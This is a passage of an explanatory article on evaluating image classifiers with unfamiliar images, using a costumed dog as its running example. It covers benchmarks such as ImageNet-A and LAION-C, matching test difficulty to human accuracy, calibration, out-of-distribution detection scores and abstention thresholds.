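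They mixed these pictures with ordinary ones and sorted them all by confidence, lowest first. A good detector of unfamiliar objects would put the ImageNet-O pictures at the front. The score is roughly the share of ImageNet-O pictures among those flagged so far, averaged as the detector works down the list. A perfect order would score 100%, and a random order about 16.7%, because one picture in six came from ImageNet-O. ResNet-50 scored 16.2% and DeiT-base 24.8%. Confidence was almost useless for spotting these objects, although they had again set up the filter to produce that result for ResNet-50.

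Hendrycks and colleagues warn that ImageNet-O also becomes trivial for a model trained on ImageNet-22K, because the model has already seen the pictures with their correct labels. They recommend the test only for models trained on the usual 1,000 categories. When they pretrained a ResNet-50 on the nearly identical ImageNet-21K, its score rose from 16.2% to 21.86%, but they discount the gain because of the overlap.

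### Where the older collections stand

Recent models no longer score poorly on ImageNet-A. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports 92.6% for its largest vision-language model, which chose among written labels without any training on the test categories. That is slightly above the 90% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for their students. The vision model in *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) scored 85.5%, and *DINOv3* (2025) reports that its model scored just below Perception Encoder on both ImageNet-A and ObjectNet.

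ImageNet-A still separates small models from large ones. The smallest Perception Encoder scored 62.4%, and SigLIP, another vision-language model of about the same size, scored 45.1%. Differences between high scores are harder to interpret. If people do get about one picture in ten wrong, some pictures must be unclear or mislabelled, and a model that scores 93% may just be better at guessing the intended label than one that scores 91%.

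Scores on the other collections have risen to different levels. The largest Perception Encoder scored 96.5% on ImageNet-R, 88.2% on ObjectNet and 76.5% on ImageNet-Sketch. The model had to choose among 200 labels for ImageNet-R and 1,000 for ImageNet-Sketch, and a longer list has more similar labels to confuse. The gap between those two scores therefore does not show that paintings are easier for the model to classify than sketches.

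Researchers still use these collections to compare models, as *Finetune Like You Pretrain* does. A high score is good evidence that a model handles this kind of picture. It may also show that the model can handle unfamiliar pictures, depending on which pictures were in its training data.

### When test images leak into training

The photograph of the costumed dog is out-of-distribution for a classifier trained only on images of animals without clothes. It probably isn't for CLIP, whose training images came from the internet, where pets in costumes are common. The same photograph can therefore test how well the first classifier handles an unfamiliar kind of image and how well CLIP retained what it learned from similar ones.

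Leaks come in two forms. A model may have trained on the test pictures themselves, as can happen when a model trained on ImageNet-22K is tested on ImageNet-O. This could also have happened with ImageNet-A, since its photographs came from public websites. Or the model may have trained on different pictures of the same kind, which is harder to rule out because a search for duplicates won't find them.

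In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) looked for leaks of the second form. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage to images. It was the standard test of distortions when most classifiers were trained on ImageNet, whose photographs are mostly clean. The researchers searched for these effects by name in LAION-400M, a collection of web images used to train vision-language models, and easily found similar pictures. They also cite earlier studies that found the same overlap for artistic styles, which casts doubt on collections of drawings as test images too.

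To measure the overlap, they used a statistic that compares two collections of images by the features a neural network extracts from them. A larger value means the collections are further apart. The distance from LAION was about 40 to ImageNet-C and about 70 to their new collection. This supports their claim that the new images are less familiar, but only relative to ImageNet-C, because there is no set distance at which images become out-of-distribution.

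### LAION-C: distortions the web does not supply

Li and colleagues designed six distortions so artificial that a web-trained model is unlikely to have met them.

- Mosaic divides the photograph into tiles and replaces each with a piece of another picture that has a similar average colour. The grid runs from 4 by 4 tiles at the mildest level to 28 by 28 at the strongest.
- Glitched shifts parts of the photograph sideways and moves its colour channels out of line.
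- Vertical lines redraws the photograph in short strokes, each with the average colour of its area.
- Geometric shapes covers the photograph with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles, stars and other figures.
- Stickers scatters 100 to 1,200 small pieces of other photographs over it.
- Luminance checkerboard makes neighbouring squares much lighter or darker.

Each distortion has five levels. The researchers applied every level of each distortion to 273 photographs from each of 16 categories, including dog, cat, bird and chair, which gave 131,040 test images. They set the strongest levels so that either people or a standard vision transformer would do no better than chance.

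For the human experiment, they recruited 20 students and excluded one who reported extreme tiredness. The participants sat in a dark cabin, 65 centimetres from the screen, and saw each image for 2.5 seconds, much longer than the 200 milliseconds that Geirhos and colleagues allowed. They then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Participants practised on other distortions first, so that they would not get used to the ones in the test. They could also earn a bonus for accuracy. Each of the 19 gave 600 answers, 11,400 in total.

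The table compares their accuracy with that of EVA-G, a large vision transformer and the best model tested, and ResNet-50, an older model. With 16 categories, chance accuracy is again 6.25%.

| Distortion | ResNet-50 | EVA-G | Average person | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 28.0% | 48.8% | 50.8% | 58.0% |
| Glitched | 20.8% | 70.8% | 71.0% | 78.7% |
| Vertical lines | 18.8% | 53.6% | 43.6% | 55.3% |
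| Geometric shapes | 21.2% | 81.0% | 34.3% | 40.4% |
| Stickers | 7.0% | 53.4% | 29.1% | 35.7% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 23.4% | 97.2% | 53.1% | 63.4% |
| All six | 19.9% | 67.5% | 47.0% | 55.2% |

GPT-4o, a general vision-language model from 2024, scored 54.1% on a sample of the images. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best people on unfamiliar images, although people were far ahead only a few years earlier.

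The overall figures depend heavily on which distortions the researchers chose. On mosaic, glitched and vertical-line images, the best people averaged 64.0% and EVA-G 57.7%. EVA-G leads overall because of the other three distortions, on which it averaged 77.2% and the best people 46.5%. The 55.2% for the "best person" probably combines the top scores of several people, since each participant seems to have seen only two of the six distortions.

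An image that nobody can identify may contain no usable information. To check this, Li and colleagues trained a large vision transformer on 336,000 other photographs with the same distortions. Its accuracy on images distorted with vertical lines rose from 51.2% to 93.6%, so those images still contained plenty of information. With the strongest stickers, which cover about 92% of the object, its accuracy reached only 14.3%. A machine can therefore learn to label most of the images, but it may do so from background details that no person would use, so the check doesn't show that people could recognise what is in them.

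Li and colleagues also calculated error consistency, which measures how often two observers are right and wrong on the same images, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. A value of 1 means perfect consistency, and 0 means no more than chance. For models compared with people, they report a range of 0.15 to 0.45 with the plotted results but 0 to 0.4 in the main text. On either range, models that match people's accuracy still make many of their mistakes on different images. It is unclear how much of this gap is specific to machines, because only one person saw each image and so there is no agreement between people to compare the models with.

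### Why difficulty has to match

Suppose a classifier makes much the same mistakes as people on slightly blurred photographs but quite different ones on very noisy photographs. The noisy photographs were also harder, and a classifier's mistakes may diverge from people's on any hard image, so this result doesn't show that the classifier handles blur as people do but noise differently.

If the test images are very easy, a person and a classifier might each get 99 of 100 right, which leaves only one mistake each to compare. If the images are so hard that neither can recognise anything, both are guessing, and any agreement is due to luck or a shared habit of guessing the same label.

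Blur and noise have no common unit, so the distortion program's settings can't be used to match their difficulty. A model's accuracy is a poor substitute because different things are hard for models and for people. In *DistortBench* (2026), people and vision-language models were asked to name the distortion in an image. People recognised the over-smoothed look left by noise removal 83.3% of the time, compared with an average of 26.2% for models. The human figures come from only three annotators and 256 images, spread over 27 distortions, and naming a distortion is a different task from naming an object. Still, a gap that large is a reason not to use a model's accuracy to decide which images are hard for people.

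### Measuring difficulty by what people get wrong

*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) uses people's accuracy as the common unit. It reanalyses the laboratory answers that Geirhos and colleagues published, treating each distortion at each strength as a separate condition. Most of the 65 conditions had four participants.

#### The formula

An accuracy a is first converted to log-odds, ln(a / (1 − a)). Accuracies on undistorted photographs bunch up just below 100%, and the conversion spreads them out into something close to a bell curve. The score for a condition is then:

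score = (mean log-odds on distorted images − mean log-odds on undistorted images) / standard deviation of the log-odds on undistorted images

In an invented example, a distortion lowers people's accuracy from 95% to 80%, and the standard deviation is 0.5. The log-odds fall from ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.944 to ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.386, so the score is (1.386 − 2.944) / 0.5, or about −3.1. This means the distortion lowered people's log-odds by about three times as much as people typically differ from one another on ordinary photographs.

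In the actual data, the log-odds on undistorted photographs had a mean of 2.14 (an accuracy of about 89.5%) and a standard deviation of 0.28. The table shows the formula's results for both sets of figures.

| Accuracy on distorted images | Score in the invented example | Score with the figures of Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | −3.1 | −2.7 |
| 50% | −5.9 | −7.6 |
| 25% | −8.1 | −11.6 |
| 6.25% (chance with 16 categories) | −11.3 | −17.3 |

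The same accuracy gets a different score in each column because the comparison group's baseline accuracy and the variation among its members differ between columns. Scores from two experiments are therefore comparable only if both used similar people, photographs and categories.

On this scale, a blur setting of 5 is about as hard for people as a setting of 1 on a filter that keeps only fine detail, although the images look nothing alike. Xu and colleagues also found seven conditions in which people's accuracy was not clearly different from normal, including sketches and photographs rotated by 90 degrees. The study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a small drop in accuracy, but an image can evidently look very unusual without being hard for people.

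#### Four ranges of difficulty

The researchers grouped the conditions by fitting overlapping bell curves to the scores. They used four curves, the best number according to a statistical criterion.

| Range | How people did | Which models made the most human-like mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | About as well as on undistorted photographs | Hard to tell, as there were few mistakes |
| Near-OOD | Moderately worse | Vision-language models and convolutional networks |
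| Far-OOD | Much worse, but better than chance | Vision-language models and vision transformers |
| Extreme-OOD | No better than chance | Left out of the comparison |

The far-OOD range is the least well defined, since few conditions fell into it and their scores were spread out. The extreme range consists of the 11 conditions in which people did no better than chance. People's mistakes in these conditions had almost nothing in common, so there was no human pattern for a model to match.

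#### How the ranking of models changes

Xu and colleagues compared 31 models with people in the near and far ranges. For each model, they averaged its error consistency and its misclassification agreement with people. Misclassification agreement is how often two observers who are both wrong choose the same wrong label. They then divided each model's average by the same average calculated between people.

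In the near range, convolutional networks made more human-like mistakes than vision transformers, even though the transformers were typically more accurate on ordinary photographs. In the far range the order reversed. Under heavy blur and heavy noise, the error consistency between convolutional networks and people fell almost to zero. Vision-language models did well in both ranges, but no model came close to the agreement between people. (One sentence in the paper's introduction gives the two designs in the opposite order, but its abstract, results and discussion all agree on this one.)

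If a tester pools the near and far ranges, the share of images from each can determine which model ranks higher. In a made-up example, a convolutional network scores 0.6 in the near range and 0.1 in the far range, while a transformer scores 0.5 and 0.4. If 90% of the test images are in the near range, the convolutional network scores higher overall, 0.55 to 0.49. If half of them are, the transformer does, 0.45 to 0.35.

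The reversal may not be due only to the models' design. The convolutional networks had trained only on ImageNet, while the vision-language models had trained on far larger collections from the web, and Xu and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of design and training. They also count EfficientNet as a vision transformer, although Lymperaiou and colleagues class it as a convolutional network. This error is unlikely to have produced the result, because EfficientNet is only one of nine models in the vision transformer group. Matching images by human difficulty also doesn't address leaks, because a model may have trained on thousands of images like one test image and none like another that people find equally hard.

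### A procedure for choosing the images

The steps below use the costume as the example, but most of them apply to any unusual feature.

1. Take new photographs where possible, and keep them off the web until the test is over. For pictures from elsewhere, record the source and date, and check whether the model's training data could have included them or others of the same kind.

2. Photograph each dog with and without the costume, in the same place, pose and light. If the classifier also gets the ordinary photograph wrong, the costume is not to blame. If it labels 90 of 100 ordinary photographs correctly and 60 of the costumed ones (invented figures), the costume has cost it 30 percentage points.

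3. Prepare several levels of disguise, such as ears only, ears and tail, a full suit that leaves the face bare, and a full suit with a hood. Each dog should appear at every level, so that a difference between levels can't come from a difference between dogs.

4. Choose the images without consulting the classifier under test. If ordinary searching turns up too few hard ones, filter them with a different classifier and report how many images each stage removed, as Hendrycks and colleagues did for dragonflies.

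5. Show the images to a small group of people who will not take part in the main experiment, and calculate a difficulty score for each level. To compare costumes with another change, such as poor lighting, pick levels of each with similar scores.

6. Drop any level at which people are only guessing. If 20 people each choose between two labels for one image at a given level, at least 15 should be right, since guessing would produce that many only about 2% of the time. If nearly everyone gives the same wrong answer, they are not guessing, because the disguise has fooled them. Those images belong in a separate group.

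7. Remove whole levels, and keep the individual images that some people got wrong at the levels that remain. Deleting every image that caused a human mistake would leave no human mistakes to compare with the classifier's.

8. Use enough images at each level, and report the levels separately. At an accuracy of 80%, the typical sampling error is 8 percentage points with 25 images, 4 with 100 and 2 with 400.

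## Reading the classifier's answer and its confidence

A tester who has asked people "What animal is this?" needs the models' answers in the same form. For the costumed dog, a classifier trained on ImageNet may return "tabby", CLIP returns whichever candidate sentence best matches the image, and a vision-language model may return "a small dog dressed up for Halloween". The tester has to convert each answer to "dog" or "cat", and the conversion method can determine whether a model appears to agree with people.

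### Merging ImageNet's labels

ImageNet has more than 100 labels for dog breeds but only five for domestic cats. After sorting the labels into the categories that people chose from, the tester has to combine the probabilities within each category. An invented classifier, for example, has 100 dog labels, 5 cat labels and some object labels. For the costumed dog, it gives "tabby" 30% and the other four cats 10% between them. Three terrier breeds get 12% each, and the other 97 breeds share 14%. The remaining 10% goes to objects such as masks.

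| Rule | Dog | Cat | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the most probable single label | 12% | 30% | Cat |
| Add up the probabilities in each category | 50% | 40% | Dog |
| Average the probabilities in each category | 0.5% | 8% | Cat |

Adding the probabilities makes sense for a question about species, because all three terriers are dogs. But it favours the category with more labels. If the classifier spread its probability evenly over every label, dogs would get 20 times as much as cats. Averaging removes that advantage but can produce absurd verdicts. If a classifier gave 90% to one breed of dog and 10% to one kind of cat, the averages would be 0.9% for dogs and 2% for cats, so the verdict would be "cat".

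The tester also has to decide which labels belong together, such as whether "lynx" counts as a cat. Geirhos and colleagues used WordNet for this step, but it is not always reliable. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found that the "herbivore" category in ImageNet's larger collection contains pictures of cattle, although WordNet does not place cattle under herbivores. They also found categories that name different parts of the same scene, such as "scuba diver" and "aqualung", where nearly all the pictures show a diver wearing an aqualung.

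An ImageNet classifier could similarly answer "mask" for the costumed dog. If the tester counts that as an error, the classifier is scored as disagreeing with people who could choose only "dog" or "cat". The tester could instead ignore the object labels and take the more probable animal, but this hides that the classifier's first choice was not an animal. The tester can report the results both ways.

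### Wording the prompts for CLIP

CLIP needs no merging, because the tester writes one sentence for each category. But small differences in alignment have large effects once CLIP multiplies them by 100. The alignments in this table are invented.

| Sentences and their alignment with the costumed dog | Verdict |
|---|---|
| "A photo of a cat" 0.26, "a photo of a dog" 0.22 | Cat, 98.2% |
| "A photo of a cat" 0.26, "a photo of a pet dog" 0.25 | Cat, 73.1% |
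| "A photo of a cat" 0.26, "a photo of a dog" 0.22, "a photo of a dog in a cat costume" 0.30 | Dog, 98.2%, if the third sentence counts as "dog" |

The third sentence describes the trick that the tester wants to study. If people had to choose between "dog" and "cat", that sentence gives CLIP a hint that they did not get. A fairer test would give both CLIP and people the options "a dog in a cat costume" and "a cat in a dog costume". A bare label can also be ambiguous, since "boxer" can mean a dog or an athlete.

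A tester who tries many wordings and keeps the one whose results best match human judgement will overstate how well the classifier agrees with people. It is better to choose the wording beforehand using other photographs, or to use several wordings and report all the results.

### Scoring answers in words

A program can look for the words "dog" and "cat" in a free-text answer, but it will misread some answers that a person would understand at once. These answers are invented.

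| Model's answer | First match for "dog" or "cat" | A person's reading |
|---|---|---|
| "A dog dressed as a cat" | Dog | Dog |
| "A cat costume on a small dog" | Cat | Dog |
| "A Pomeranian in fancy dress" | No match | Dog |
| "A furry pet with pointed ears" | No match | Unclear |

The program finds one "dog" where a person finds three. The conversion can also change how models compare with each other, since in tests by Kisel and colleagues it helped one model far more than another.

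Two people can score the free-text answers separately, using written rules and without knowing which model produced each answer. They should record unclear answers as unclear rather than as mistakes. A free-text answer has no single probability that corresponds to a classifier's confidence. Asking the same question 20 times and counting the "dog" answers measures how repeatable the answer is, not how confident the model is.

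### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Of the images it labels with 80% confidence, it should get about 80% right. To calculate the expected calibration error, a tester groups the answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its number of answers. If 200 answers have an average confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 65%, and another 800 have an average confidence of 98% and an accuracy of 94%, the error is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.2 percentage points.

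Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, found that this error was 0.8 to 1.7 points for four convolutional networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, but 11.5 to 13.5 points on retinal scans. The training and test scans had different mixes of diagnoses, which probably contributed to the higher error. On noisy versions of CIFAR-10 pictures, the average confidence of 14 other networks exceeded their accuracy by 38 points, so good calibration on ordinary images evidently does not guarantee good calibration on damaged ones.

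Calibration is measured over a whole set of images, so a classifier can look well calibrated while being overconfident on a rare kind of image. For example, a classifier might label 1,000 ordinary photographs with 98% confidence and get 980 right. If it then labels ten costumed dogs "cat" with the same confidence, its overall accuracy falls only to 97.0%. That is still close to 98%, even though the classifier got every costumed dog wrong.

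A common correction, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by a constant before the softmax. With a constant of 2, the costumed dog's gap falls from 4 to 2, and its confidence falls from 98.2% to 88.1%. But the confidence for an ordinary cat with the same gap also falls to 88.1%, so confidence still does not distinguish the two images. To test how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, Kalita and Singh measured the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The result was 0.876 both before and after temperature scaling.

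### Why confidence need not fall far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that in a common type of network, confidence can rise towards 100%, instead of falling, as images become less like the training data.

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Networks apply it to their intermediate results, so each unit is either off or passes its input on unchanged. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds constants, so each score changes linearly with the image. The proof uses this fact in four steps.

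1. Multiply every pixel value in an image by a factor that keeps growing. The results lie on a straight line leading away from an all-black image.
2. There are finitely many combinations of units that are on and off. Each combination applies to a convex region of possible images, which means that a straight line cannot leave the region and come back. Beyond some factor, the line must therefore stay in one region for good.
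3. In that region, each label's score equals the factor times a fixed slope, plus a constant.
4. The label with the steepest slope pulls further and further ahead, and softmax gives it a probability that approaches 100%.

In a made-up example, the cat score in the final region is 3 times the factor plus 1, and the dog score is 2 times the factor plus 2, so the cat score is higher by the factor minus 1. At a factor of 1, the classifier is split evenly. Its confidence in "cat" is 98.2% at a factor of 5 and 99.99% at 10. Confidence also approaches 100% as the factor grows for almost every other starting image, provided that no two labels have identical slopes for every pixel in the final region.

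Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. To test whether the effect still occurs within this limit, they scaled up random noise until a network trained on CIFAR-10 reached 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 8.1. They then clipped the pixel values to the permitted range. The network still had more than 95% confidence on 99.9% of these noise images.

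The effect was milder with real photographs. The same network's confidence averaged 94.9% on ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures, 80.0% on house numbers and 73.8% on classrooms. These drops were too small to be a reliable warning, since a confidence cut-off that passed 95% of the ordinary pictures also passed 78.3% of the house numbers and 66.7% of the classrooms.

A photo of a costumed dog has ordinary pixel values, so it is not far away in the theorem's sense. The proof shows only that this type of network has no built-in tendency to lose confidence on unfamiliar images. Some classifiers do, such as radial basis function networks, in which each score depends on the image's distance from the training examples. Hein and colleagues proved that these networks' probabilities approach an even split far from all the training examples. Their theorem about ReLU networks does not cover vision transformers,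 whose attention steps are not straight-line functions.

### How the main detection scores work

A detector scores each image and flags those that score below a cut-off. Developers often set the cut-off so that 95% of ordinary images pass. Detectors differ mainly in what they measure.

The simplest score is the highest softmax probability, which is the classifier's confidence. The costumed dog scores 98.2% and passes any cut-off below that.

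The energy score is the logarithm of the softmax denominator, so it reflects how high the raw scores are overall. An image with raw scores of 6 and 2 has an energy score of 6.02, and one with raw scores of −6 and −10 has an energy score of −5.98. The confidence is the same for both, but a cut-off of 0 would pass the first image and flag the second. The costumed dog would pass if the costume produced raw scores as high as a real cat's.

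The third approach measures distance in feature space. A network's features are the numbers its last layer uses to calculate the scores. The widely used Mahalanobis score takes four steps to calculate.

1. Average the features of the training images for each label.
2. Measure how much the features vary around those averages, and how they vary together.
3. Calculate the new image's distance from each label's average, counting a difference for less if the feature normally varies a lot.
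4. Keep the smallest distance and flag the image if it is too large.

Suppose a network has two unrelated features, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. Cats average (4, 1), dogs average (1, 4) and the costumed dog is at (3.5, 2). Measured in standard deviations, its squared distance is (0.5 / 1)² + (1 / 0.5)² = 4.25 from the cat average and (2.5 / 1)² + (2 / 0.5)² = 22.25 from the dog average. If the features follow bell curves, 95% of ordinary cats have a squared distance below about 6, so the detector accepts the costumed dog as a fairly typical cat.

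### The wrong-question argument

Li, Lu and colleagues argue that detectors of this kind cannot reliably tell whether an image comes from outside the training distribution, because they rely on a classifier trained only on known categories. The classifier's probabilities show only whether the choice of label is uncertain, and its features show only whether those features are unusual.

A classifier can have low confidence in its answer for an ordinary photograph, for example when the photograph shows two objects from the label list and the probability is split between them. Confidence and similar scores separated such photographs from pictures of unknown categories with a success of only about 0.6. Confidence can also be high for an unfamiliar picture. On pictures of striped textures, which matched none of the labels, the scores did no better than chance.

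To find out whether better use of the features would help, Li and colleagues trained a simple program on examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real detector would not have. Even this program could not fully separate the two on the harder collections. With features from the largest network, a vision transformer trained on internet-scale data, the program's error was above 5%. They call this error irreducible. That may be too strong, since the program could draw only straight boundaries through the features, and a more flexible one might do better.

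They also restricted the Mahalanobis score to the features that best separated a given unfamiliar collection from ImageNet, which improved its results by more than ten percentage points on average. But the features that worked best for one collection could make the score worse at detecting others, so a developer would have to know in advance which kind of unfamiliar images to look for.

Another popular idea is to compare several networks, which works only if they disagree about unfamiliar images. More training data tends to make them agree, even about images the data did not cover. When the researchers tested a related statistical method on airplanes, dogs and trucks, it became worse at detecting unfamiliar images as the training data grew.

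A model could instead learn, without labels, how probable each image is among ordinary photographs. But it would not learn how probable the image is among unfamiliar ones. For example, if each image were a single number, ordinary images might follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar images one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The model would flag −1.5 before 1, because −1.5 is rarer among ordinary images. Yet −1.5 almost certainly comes from the ordinary group, while 1 is equally likely to come from either.

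The costume fits the argument. A network trained on unclothed cats and dogs needs features for ears, whiskers and tails, and the costume supplies all of them. A feature for felt or elastic straps would not help it tell the two animals apart. If the costumed dog's features fall among the cats', no cut-off on any of these scores can reject it without also rejecting real cats. An ImageNet network may do better, since labels such as "mask" make features for clothing useful. Li and colleagues accept that training on many categories generally helps.

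They also point out that developers must choose between detecting unusual images and handling them correctly. An animal shelter, for example, would rather get the label "dog" than a warning that the dog is dressed strangely.

Some poor results may come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose "unfamiliar" images included a category from the training data. After the researchers corrected this, a detector's score rose from 0.326 to 0.911. They consider their finding compatible with Li and colleagues' argument, because they also measured a gap between ordinary detectors and one that had seen the unfamiliar images.

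### When a detector notices the odd feature

Researchers usually assume that an unfamiliar image is harder to detect the more it resembles the training images. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect In Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports an exception. Its title refers to an experiment in which many people counting basketball passes failed to notice a person in a gorilla costume. People in such experiments are more likely to notice something unexpected if it resembles what they are watching for.

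The researchers tested 40 detection methods on medical images containing marks of different colours. The methods worked better when a mark was similar in colour to the area the classifier used for its diagnosis. Felt ears the colour of fur might therefore be easier to detect than bright green ones. This is speculative because the experiment did not involve costumes, but it is a good reason to photograph the same costume in several colours.

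### What the scores respond to

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky built ImageNet-OOD to find out whether detectors respond to unknown categories or merely to unusual-looking pictures. They chose 31,807 pictures from 637 categories outside ImageNet's 1,000 labels, keeping the style as close to ImageNet's as possible. They tested nine detection scores on 13 convolutional networks. The table gives the averages for three of the scores, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

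| Score | Finding unknown categories among ordinary photographs | Finding unknown categories among drawings, toys and other renditions of known ones | Finding wrong answers among ordinary photographs and unknown categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.798 | 0.480 | 0.869 |
| Energy | 0.799 | 0.389 | 0.831 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.648 | 0.378 | 0.659 |

All three scores fall below 0.5 in the middle column, meaning they flagged a painting of a known category more readily than a photograph of an unknown object. The costumed dog is also a known category in an unfamiliar form, so a detector may flag it for looking odd while accepting an animal that the classifier was not trained on. Energy was meant to improve on softmax probability, but it did no better with ordinary photographs and clearly worse with renditions.

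Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky also zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich that a ResNet-50 had labelled correctly. The label stayed correct, and the network's confidence fell only from about 100% to 98%, still higher than its confidence on 95.3% of the ImageNet-OOD pictures. The energy score fell much further. It had been higher than the scores of 99% of those pictures, but after the zoom it was higher than only 83.7% of them.

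They then repeated the test with untrained networks. No image is more familiar than any other to such a network, so a sound detector should have performed at chance. Instead, blurry pictures scored as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar, so the scores depend partly on the picture itself, independent of training.

### Rejecting wrong answers instead of strange images

A shelter does not need to know whether a photograph is unusual if the classifier labels it correctly. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, propose judging a detector by whether it rejects wrong answers and keeps right ones. Their error rate is:

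error rate = (right answers rejected + wrong answers kept) / all images

Under this rule, a detector should reject the costumed dog if the classifier labels it "cat" and keep it if the label is "dog". The researchers set the cut-off using training images the classifier had labelled correctly. They then tested nine detection scores with 45 classifiers on eight collections.

No score consistently beat softmax probability by a significant margin. With VGG19, an older convolutional network, and a cut-off that passed 99% of the correctly labelled training images, the error rate was 31.8% for softmax probability, 34.1% for energy and 73.0% for Mahalanobis distance. When the cut-off passed 95% instead, the error rate was 21.8% for softmax probability and 21.3% for energy, so the order of the best scores depended on the cut-off.

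The usual test makes softmax probability look worse than it is, because the test counts every ordinary photograph as one that a detector should accept, including those that the classifier gets wrong. Under this test on ResNet-50, softmax probability accepted 27.5 percentage points more unfamiliar images than GradNorm, a score based on how the network would adjust during training. When Zhu and colleagues counted only photographs that the classifier labelled correctly as ordinary, softmax probability accepted 16.6 points fewer unfamiliar images than GradNorm.

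The researchers used each collection's existing labels to represent human expectations and, despite the title, collected no new judgements from people. Those labels would be inadequate for pictures that people disagree about. Four of the eight collections contained only categories that the classifiers had not been trained to recognise. Every answer for those pictures counted as wrong, so a different mix of collections would have produced different averages.

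### Small changes to the image

A tester could also change the photograph slightly and see whether the label stays the same. Kalita and Singh tried this with six mild changes: a rotation of two degrees, small increases in brightness and contrast, faint noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score combines the share of changes that didn't alter the label with the average shift in confidence.

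On undamaged images, this worked less well than confidence alone. Across 48 runs with convolutional networks, it scored 0.819 at separating right from wrong answers, against 0.876 for confidence, and took 8 to 15 times as much computing time. It also did worse than confidence for pictures from unfamiliar collections, scoring 0.841 against 0.890 on house numbers and 0.844 against 0.853 on CIFAR-100.

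Kalita and Singh explain this with an inequality. A change can replace the winning label only if:

gap between the top two scores ≤ √2 × size of the change in the scores

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the scores. If the cat score leads the dog score by 4, lowering the cat score by 2 and raising the dog score by 2 just produces a tie. The size of that change is √(2² + 2²) = 2.83, which is the gap of 4 divided by √2. Labels therefore change mostly when the gap is small, and the gap can already be read from the original scores. Among images with similar gaps, the size of the change was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, with a success of 0.515.

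The method did help when something had distorted the confidence. On pictures with added noise, the consistency score beat the gap by 0.05 to 0.11. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a label that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise. The method also helped with adversarial examples when the attacker did not account for the detector. But when the researchers trained a combined detector on other kinds of damage and tested it on noise, the gain from adding consistency shrank to 0.002.

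A classifier can keep the same wrong label under all six changes, since none of them removes the dog's costume. If it labels the dog "cat" because of the felt ears, the ears will still be there after a two-degree rotation. On the retinal scans, the networks kept over 90% of their labels under the small changes, but only 57% to 66% of their labels were correct.

### Machine confidence and human accuracy

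Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* that a classifier's confidence is a poor guide to how easy an image is for people. A tester therefore can't safely skip the high-confidence images when collecting human answers. The study compared three sets of human labels for CIFAR-10 pictures with the answers of 13 classifiers. The human labels were 81.9% to 82.8% accurate, and the classifiers were 84.5% to 90.0% accurate.

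The researchers fitted straight lines to classifier and human accuracy at different levels of classifier confidence. The slope was 1.00 for classifiers and 0.11 for people. If confidence and accuracy are on the same scale, a rise in classifier confidence from 50% to 90% goes with a rise of 40 percentage points in classifier accuracy and about 4 in human accuracy. When they ranked pictures by how many classifiers got them right, the slopes were 1.00 for classifiers and 0.08 for people.

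People were more accurate than the classifiers on pictures where the classifiers had low confidence, which supports passing those pictures to a person. But when the researchers measured difficulty by how long people took or how much they disagreed, both people and classifiers did worse on the harder pictures.

The evidence comes from tiny pictures labelled by online workers, some of whom probably rushed. Careless mistakes can happen on even easy pictures and would flatten the slope for people. The classifiers had also learned from those imperfect labels. Liu, Wei and colleagues did not test costumes, but a tester would still be unwise to assume that people find an image easy because a classifier is 98% confident.

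### Choosing when to abstain

Confidence can still help decide when a classifier should abstain. In a hypothetical test, a shelter has 1,000 ordinary photographs of cats and dogs and 100 of dogs in cat costumes. People agree about the species in all of them. The classifier answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold.

| Threshold | Ordinary photographs answered | Confident mistakes on ordinary photographs | Costumed dogs labelled "dog" | Confident mistakes on costumed dogs |
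|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 (100%) | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| 80% | 950 (95%) | 20 | 28 | 50 |
| 90% | 900 (90%) | 12 | 22 | 45 |
| 95% | 840 (84%) | 7 | 15 | 38 |
| 99% | 700 (70%) | 2 | 5 | 22 |

Raising the threshold to 95% removes 33 of the 40 mistakes on ordinary photographs, but only 22 of the 60 on costumed dogs. It also makes the classifier's answers on costumed dogs less reliable. Without a threshold, 60% of those answers are wrong. At 95%, the classifier answers 53 and gets 38 wrong, or 72%.

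The shelter could adopt the bird-or-bicycle contest's requirement of 80% correct answers on ordinary images. The classifier labels 833 of the 1,000 ordinary photographs correctly at the 95% threshold, but only 698 at 99%, so 95% is the strictest threshold in the table that meets the requirement. The shelter should choose its threshold using separate photographs, because a threshold chosen on the test photographs may work better on them than on new ones.

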